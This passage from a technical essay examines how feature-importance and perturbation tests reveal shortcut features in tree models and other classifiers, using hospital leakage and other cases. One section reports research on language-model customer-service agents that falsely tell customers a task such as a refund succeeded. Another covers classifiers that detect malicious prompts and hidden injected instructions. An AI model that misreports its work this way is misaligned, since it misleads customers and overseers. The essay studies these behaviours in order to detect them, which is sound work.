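
| Diagnostic code | Odds ratio | MDI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter for palliative care | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Do-not-resuscitate status | Below 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Acute respiratory failure | Below 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Cardiac arrest | 2 | 12 | 3 |
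| Brain death | 3 | Below 20 | Below 20 |

The top-20 lists from both tree models are a clear warning of leakage, since doctors often decide on palliative care or against resuscitation when they already expect a patient to die. But neither list includes brain death, the most obvious leak, probably because it is rare. The odds ratio compares patients with and without a code, however few have it, whereas MDI also depends on how many cases a split affects.

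This keeps the score of a rare code low, even if the code predicts death perfectly. Ramadan and colleagues excluded codes with a variance below 0.0001, so the rarest remaining ones marked about one admission in 10,000. If every patient with such a code died, a split on it at the root would lower the Gini index by about 0.0002 from an initial 0.039, so the code could receive only about 0.5 percent of the available credit.

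XGBoost's list contains some surprising codes, such as a fractured shoulder blade in fifth place and a superficial eye injury in 17th. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record a minor eye injury when a patient has no serious problems, so the code signals a low risk of death. They did not test this explanation, and the importance score does not show whether the code raises or lowers the predicted risk. A simpler possible explanation is that XGBoost's default importance is the average gain per split, so a rare code can rank high if the model uses it in only one or two splits that happen to reduce the loss a lot.

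These models had only diagnostic codes as inputs, so importance scores were not needed to show that they rely on them. According to the dataset's documentation, staff assign the codes after discharge, and this timing, rather than the scores, shows that the codes leak information. The problem affects every column, so deleting the highest-ranked ones would not solve it.

The researchers do not report how well a model performs with only the codes that doctors would have known at admission. Some codes, such as those for diabetes or a broken leg, would have been known early and might predict deaths legitimately. The AUC of 0.97 therefore mixes real prediction with hindsight in unknown proportions. Even the flags that mark a condition as present on admission don't reliably separate the two, because staff add them after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only information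 that the record system had already stored when the prediction was made.

They also reviewed 92 studies that used data from the same hospital to predict an event during a patient's stay. Of these, 37 included diagnostic codes from that stay, despite the warning in the documentation. An importance list can prompt a researcher to look up when staff record a column, but checking this for every column before training would prevent the problem.

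### A detector of false success claims

A language model that carries out customer-service tasks with software tools may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database shows none. Advani (2026) called this error "false success" in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and trained an XGBoost model to detect it. The data came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service that checks the final state of the database after each conversation. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 ended in failure, and Advani classified 616 of these as false successes.

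The detector distinguishes false successes from genuine ones by the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message. To label the failures, Advani searched the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", and excluded messages that admitted failure. Every false success in the training data therefore contains one of the search phrases, while a genuine success need not contain any. This means the detector could take a shortcut and reach a high score partly by reconstructing the search rule.

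The three features with the highest gain scores are "has been", "successfully" and "been successfully", and several others in the top 30 also match the search phrases. This suggests that the model relies on those phrases as a shortcut, and the importance list works well here as a screening test.

According to Advani, the top 30 features account for 22 percent of the total gain, and 1,859 features have a score above zero. It takes about 140 features to reach half of the total and about 910 to reach 90 percent. The published scores should be treated with caution because the 30 listed values add up to about 50 percent, not 22, and the list contains "has been" twice.

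To test whether the detector depends on the search phrases, Advani removed the top 30 features and trained a new detector. The AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.939. Advani concludes that the signal is not concentrated in a small set of trigger words. This is well supported as a claim about the data, because a new model can get almost all of the same information from the other words in the closing messages.

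But the result does not show how much the original detector relied on the 30 features. If a table contained an exact copy of the shortcut S, deleting S and retraining would not reduce accuracy, even if the original tree had relied entirely on S. Likewise, the original detector may depend heavily on "has been" and "successfully", and the retrained one may use other words that occur in the same messages.

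Some traces of the search phrases also remained after the retraining. The detector's vocabulary includes single words as well as pairs, and "been" is not among the 30 deleted features. A message that contains "has been" also contains "been", so the new detector could still recognise much of the search rule. Dilution makes such substitutes easy to overlook in a list of scores.

Advani also trained a detector on the conversation without its closing message, and it still reached an AUC of 0.924. This is better evidence that the labels reflect more than the search phrases, since the new detector's input excluded the text Advani searched. But this detector is again a different model, so the result does not show what the detector trained on closing messages uses.

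The comparison before and after deleting the 30 features also used a random split, so the same customer-service tasks appear in both the training and the test data. Words specific to a task can then help the detector, for instance if agents often fail at that task. When Advani tested the original kind of detector on new tasks, its AUC fell to 0.825. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUC averaged 0.665. Much of what the detector learns from the closing messages is therefore specific to the tasks and domains in its training data. Advani does not report whether deleting the 30 features would matter more on new tasks.

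A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the overlap between labels and inputs. Its agents record success or failure in a database field, and the detector receives only the sequence of software commands they used. The detector reached an AUC of 0.953 on new tasks, which supports the idea that false success leaves traces other than confident wording. But this detector uses different inputs and separates false successes from admitted failures, so its result can't rule out that the tau2-bench detector relies on search phrases.

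In one small experiment on the existing detector, Advani took 50 conversations in which the agent had admitted failure and had a language model rewrite the closing message as a confident claim of success, leaving everything else the same. The detector classified 10 of the 50 rewritten conversations as false successes. Advani treats these changed classifications as a vulnerability, but they are correct by the paper's own definition, because the rewritten messages claim successes that never happened. On that reading, the 40 conversations the detector missed are more worrying. The language model rewrote whole messages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the 30 features. Measuring the detector's reliance on them would require changing only those words and counting how many of its predictions change.

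## Tests that change the feature, the data or the model

An analyst can change the words in a message or the values in a column and count how many predictions change. The analyst can also retrain the model without the column, divide each prediction among the features, or try the model on cases from another source. Most of these tests show whether a model uses a column, and some show whether that use does harm. Different tests of the same column in the same model can give results ranging from a large effect to none.

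### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance is the drop in accuracy after shuffling one feature's values across the cases, usually averaged over several shuffles. In the two-feature example, the predicted class always equals the shortcut S, so shuffling S lowers the expected accuracy from 90 to 50 percent. Shuffling the core feature C changes no predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. These results are the same for both trees in the example, whereas S's share of the MDI was 91 percent in one tree and 49 percent in the other.

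The result also depends on the performance measure, because C does affect the predicted probabilities. Their mean squared error rises from 0.075 to 0.114 after shuffling C, and to 0.296 after shuffling S. Accuracy is the right measure if the hospital acts only on the predicted class, but squared error is better if doctors read the probabilities.

Permutation importance misses any use of a column that doesn't affect accuracy on average. In scikit-learn's Titanic example, shuffling the column of random numbers barely lowers accuracy on the test set but lowers it clearly more on the training set, because the forest has used the column to memorise passengers. When the developers required at least 20 passengers per leaf, training accuracy fell from 100 to 81.0 percent, test accuracy rose from 81.4 to 83.2 percent, and the random columns became less important in both sets. The share of predictions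 that change after the shuffle, which is 50 percent for S, measures reliance more directly and requires no labels.

On held-out cases from the same source as the training data, the 40-point loss makes S look like the model's most valuable feature and doesn't reveal that it is a shortcut. In the second region, where S is unrelated to the label, accuracy is 50 percent before and after the shuffle, so S has an importance of zero even though it determines every prediction. The analyst has to look at the accuracy before the shuffle to see the harm.

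Shuffling can also miss a shortcut when the feature has copies or is a rare flag. If a forest divides its splits evenly among eight exact copies of S, shuffling one copy affects about an eighth of the trees, too few to change the forest's decisions. Each copy then has an importance of zero, although shuffling all eight together lowers accuracy by the full 40 points. Shuffling a flag that marks one case in 100 changes its value in at most two cases in 100, so accuracy can fall by no more than two points. A better test for such a flag is to switch it off in the marked cases and count how many predictions change.

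Permutation importance takes little computation because it requires new predictions but no retraining. Scikit-learn's example, which trains two forests and calculates four sets of scores with ten shuffles per column, runs in about eight seconds.

### Impossible cases and conditional permutation

Shuffling a column that depends on others can create impossible cases. If one hospital has only old scanners and another has only new ones, shuffling the scanner type creates records of patients scanned with new scanners at the hospital that has only old ones. In 2021, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou found that correlated features get inflated importance because the model has to extrapolate to such cases.

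Foote and Krizanc simulated 500 cases with eight features. Six of the features formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and the other two were independent. Permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while conditional permutation, which Foote and Krizanc treated as the ground truth, ranked them first.

Conditional permutation shuffles a column only among cases that are similar in the correlated features, so a patient can swap scanner types only with patients from the same hospital. In the two-feature example, the analyst would shuffle S separately among the cases with C equal to 1 and those with C equal to 0. Of the 50 cases with C at 1, 40 have a positive label and 37 have S at 1. After the shuffle, S is right for 74 percent of the positive cases and 26 percent of the negative ones, so the expected accuracy is

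$$\frac{40 \times 0.74 + 10 \times 0.26}{50} = 64.4\%$$

The cases with C at 0 give the same result, so the importance of S is 25.6 points instead of 40, although the model relies on S just as much as before. It is lower because C contains part of the information in S, and the conditional shuffle preserves that part. If the table also held an exact copy of S, every case in a group would have the same value of S and the shuffle would change nothing. S would then have a conditional importance of zero even if the model used only S.

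Conditional permutation can overlook a shortcut that several columns share, so it is a doubtful ground truth for an audit. Foote and Krizanc report that it works for datasets of up to about 500 cases but becomes computationally intractable for larger ones, though the evidence they cite dates from 2010.

Cases that are impossible today may also become common after deployment. If the first hospital buys new scanners, its patients will look like the ones that shuffling created. A column with high ordinary importance but low conditional importance may therefore deserve attention, because the predictions could change if its correlation with the other columns broke down. But a shuffle breaks all of the column's correlations at once, so the resulting loss of accuracy is a poor estimate of the effect of any particular change.

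### Retraining without the column

Ablation with retraining avoids artificial cases. The analyst deletes a column, trains a new model and compares its performance with the old model's. In the example, a tree retrained without S predicts from C and reaches 80 percent, a loss of 10 points. The table shows the results of three tests on a model whose predictions always equal S.

| Test of S | Loss of accuracy | Loss if the table also holds an exact copy of S |
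|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 40 points | 40 points |
| Conditional permutation | 25.6 points | 0 |
| Ablation with retraining | 10 points | 0 |

The original model relies entirely on S in every row. Ablation shows whether other columns can replace S, not whether the original model used it. This is why removing the 30 highest-ranked words from the detector of false success claims barely reduced its performance.

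Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, make the same distinction and report an ablation study on simulated data. Their models separate gamma rays from other cosmic particles by the flashes of light that both cause in the atmosphere. They measured performance with a quality factor, the share of gamma rays kept divided by the square root of the share of background events kept. With 15 features from several telescopes, deleting the width of the image lowered a random forest's quality factor of 5.79 by 1.44. The same deletion lowered LightGBM's quality factor of 6.73 by only 0.13, while deleting a distance feature lowered it the most, by 1.02.

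Pagliaro and La Barbera conclude that the two kinds of model use the information differently. They may be right, but the small loss does not show that the original LightGBM model made little use of width. Another feature, density, is the logarithm of the image's size divided by the product of its width and length. A retrained model can therefore recover the width from density, size and length, and LightGBM may be better at this. The results are also preliminary and have no margins of error.

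Ablation is more useful for detecting harm when the analyst compares the models on data from elsewhere. In the second region, the original tree is right in 50 percent of cases and the retrained one in 80 percent. On test data from the original source, retraining lowers accuracy by 10 points, so a team that chose the more accurate model on that test data would keep the shortcut. Ablation requires one training run per column or group, which is acceptable for 15 features but often not for thousands of genes.

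### Dividing each prediction among the features

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble without trying every combination of features. For each case, the values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. The values are signed, so they could have shown whether the code for a superficial eye injury raised or lowered the predicted risk of death in the hospital study. They can also reveal a rare flag that strongly affects predictions for the few patients who have it.

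TreeSHAP offers a path-dependent version of Shapley values as well as the interventional one. The path-dependent version follows both branches of any split on an unknown feature and weights each branch by its number of training cases. The table shows the average absolute Shapley values for the predicted probability in the two-feature example.

| Version | First split | S | C | Share of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
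| Interventional | S or C | 0.333 | 0.140 | 70% |
| Path-dependent | S | 0.366 | 0.124 | 75% |
| Path-dependent | C | 0.294 | 0.220 | 57% |

The interventional values depend only on the model's outputs, so they are the same for both trees. The path-dependent values change with the order of the splits, as MDI does, though less strongly. The interventional version is therefore better for measuring reliance, although it can create impossible cases, as ordinary permutation can.

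TreeSHAP also reflects the fitted trees' bias toward features with many values. When Loecher repeated Strobl and colleagues' simulation, in which all five features are noise, SHAP values were much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories. A meaningless record number can therefore rank near the top of a SHAP chart too. In Loecher's version of Li and colleagues' simulation, SHAP values had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.10 for MDI and 0.65 for permutation importance. The AUC for SHAP was 0.56 when Loecher used only training cases and 0.73 when he used only out-of-bag cases.

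In 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods, such as SHAP, whose values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and whose values for a sum of models equal the sum of the values for each model. For sufficiently flexible classes of models, these methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds when a feature changes.

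This can happen, for example, in a model with one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. One tree predicts a positive label above 0.50, while another predicts it between 0.26 and 0.76. Both predict positive for half of all cases, so the feature's Shapley value for a case at 0.75 is 0.5 in either tree. Raising the feature to 0.80 changes the second tree's prediction but not the first's, even though the Shapley values were the same.

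The theorems show only that these methods can fail for some models. They also concern the model's behaviour around a particular case, so averages over many cases might still indicate how much a model depends on a column. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly on changed inputs, which is easy with tabular data.

### Holding out a whole source

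If the training data come from several hospitals, an analyst can imitate deployment by training on all but one and testing on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with datasets instead of hospitals, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. It tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email. These were linear models that took a language model's internal activations as input, so the results are only indirect evidence about trees.

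With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on test prompts from the same datasets as the training data, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. With three other language models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. The drop varied widely between datasets, with accuracy falling by 25.4 points on one held-out dataset and 1.2 points on another.

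Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a model could often infer the label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations with up to 96.6 percent accuracy. But recognising the dataset cannot explain the whole gap in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

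To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's coefficient $w_j$ in the full model with its coefficient $w_j^{(-i)}$ in the model trained without dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention $r_j$ near 1 means that the coefficient hardly depends on any one dataset. A negative value means that the feature's effect reverses when a particular dataset is left out. Fomin calculated retention for features that ideally each represent a single concept, and classed 14 of the 50 with the largest coefficients (28 percent) as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. The share would have been 14 percent with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56 percent with a cut-off of 0.7.

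Removing the 14 features lowered the AUC by only 0.001 because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 features caused the gap. Low retention may also have a harmless cause. When two features are correlated, a small change in the data can make a linear model shift weight from one to the other, and taking the minimum over all datasets picks out the most extreme shift. Tree ensembles have no such coefficients, but an analyst could compare permutation importance across the held-out sources instead. MDI would be less suitable because it can change when the trees merely split on the same features in a different order.

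Source holdout tests for harm directly, but it requires one training run per source. A drop in performance does not show which column is responsible. It does not even show that a shortcut caused the drop, because the new source may have different patients or assign labels differently. Source holdout also misses shortcuts that all sources share. If doctors at every hospital order a blood test only when they suspect pneumonia, the presence of a result will predict pneumonia in the held-out hospital too. For the same reason, holding out whole recordings did not expose the timestamp shortcut in the CyberFlowIoT data.

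### Edits that leave the correct answer unchanged

Edits can isolate the effect of a single cue. The first stage of *UNMASK*, which compares error rates with and without a cue, can flag the cue because of something else that accompanies it. The method therefore has a language model remove the cue from each text with as few changes as possible and without altering the meaning. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. A cue counts as exploited if removing it causes a statistically significant drop, of at least a set size, in the classifier's probability for the associated label.

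The researchers tested ten cues in classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier based on the language model BERT relied on nine of the cues, and one based on RoBERTa relied on six. One cue was the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data, but neither classifier relied on it, so a score calculated from the data alone would have wrongly flagged it as a shortcut.

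These edits are not perfectly controlled. When a text contained several cues, the language model removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each cue's individual effect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

In tabular data, the analyst can edit the values directly. For example, changing a patient's hospital code to another hospital's tests whether the model uses the code. The ward and scanner type should change too, so that the record remains plausible. The patient would have the same illness at either hospital, so if the predicted class changes, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong. This test reveals errors without labels from the new hospital, but it doesn't measure how often they will occur there.

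Tanaka and colleagues applied the same principle to features that an analyst could not sensibly edit one at a time, when they stretched the scale of their optimisation problems. They call this procedure the Rubber Ruler Test. To create a random stretching function, they draw a smooth random curve $s$ and accumulate its exponential:

$$\psi(t)=\frac{\int_0^t e^{s(u)}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{s(u)}\,du}$$

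The exponential is always positive, so $\psi$ never decreases and the ranking of the solutions stays the same. The table shows the $R^2$ of tree ensembles alongside that of the neural network from the main experiment.

| Model | All features, original problems | All features, stretched problems | Only features that stretching cannot alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
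| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

All three models did worse than their restricted counterparts on the stretched problems, so the test shows that the models used the shortcut and that using it harmed them under this particular shift. The neural network's $R^2$ was between −0.04 and 0.13 with four more sets of stretching functions, so the published 0.23 shows relatively mild harm. It is less certain that the full model would do worse than the restricted one on other kinds of problem, because the confidence interval for this difference included zero when the researchers allowed for variation among the 24 functions behind their problems.

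Tanaka and colleagues also show how reliance on a shortcut increases the error. Let $h$ be the prediction, $y$ the correct answer and $\bar h$ the average prediction for cases with the same core features. If the shortcut adds no information to the core features in deployment, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2]$$

The last term measures how much the shortcut moves the predictions. Suppose S is a coin flip in the second region, unrelated to C and the label. A tree that always outputs the value of S then has a mean squared error of 0.5. Averaging its predictions over S would give a constant prediction of 0.5 with an error of 0.25, so reliance on S doubles the error.

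A test of this kind requires a change that is known not to affect the correct answers. Otherwise, a drop in performance may only mean that the model failed to follow a change in those answers. In a hospital table, for example, an analyst could add a year to every timestamp or renumber the patient records, neither of which should change a diagnosis. The test identifies a group of features rather than a single column. It requires no retraining and takes little work if the features are easy to recalculate.

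### An order for an audit

An audit can start with impurity scores, because they take almost no effort to compute, and move on to more demanding tests only where a result justifies them.

1. **Read the scores.** Calculate MDI or total gain for every column and add up the scores of columns that carry the same signal. An expert then marks the columns whose meaning could change where the model will be used, looking well beyond the top ten. Rare flags and columns with informative missing values belong on the list whatever their scores. If a column won't be available at prediction time, or an identifier has a high MDI but an out-of-bag score near zero, delete it and retrain straight away. The other marked columns go on to the next step.

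2. **Test for use.** Shuffle each marked group together in held-out cases and count the changed predictions. For rare flags, look only at the cases that have them. If almost nothing changes, the model makes little use of the group and there is no reason to test it further. If many predictions change, repeat the test with edits that produce plausible records. An effect that disappears came from impossible cases and matters only if deployment could make them possible. An effect that remains justifies a test for harm.

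3. **Test for harm.** Use labelled cases from another source if there are any, and otherwise a transformation that should not affect the answer. This step is worthwhile even if the expert found nothing suspicious, because a shortcut can hide in a legitimate column or be spread over many. A clear drop in performance justifies changing the model. If no marked column explains the drop, TreeSHAP values for the new errors can suggest which columns to edit next.

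4. **Retrain and compare.** Train a model without the harmful group and compare it with the old one on the other source, not just on the original test set. If the new model does better there, it should replace the old one. If it does just as badly, other columns may be carrying the same signal, so the audit returns to the first step with the new model's scores. If the deleted columns also contained legitimate information, adding transformed training cases may work better than deletion, as it did for Tanaka and colleagues.
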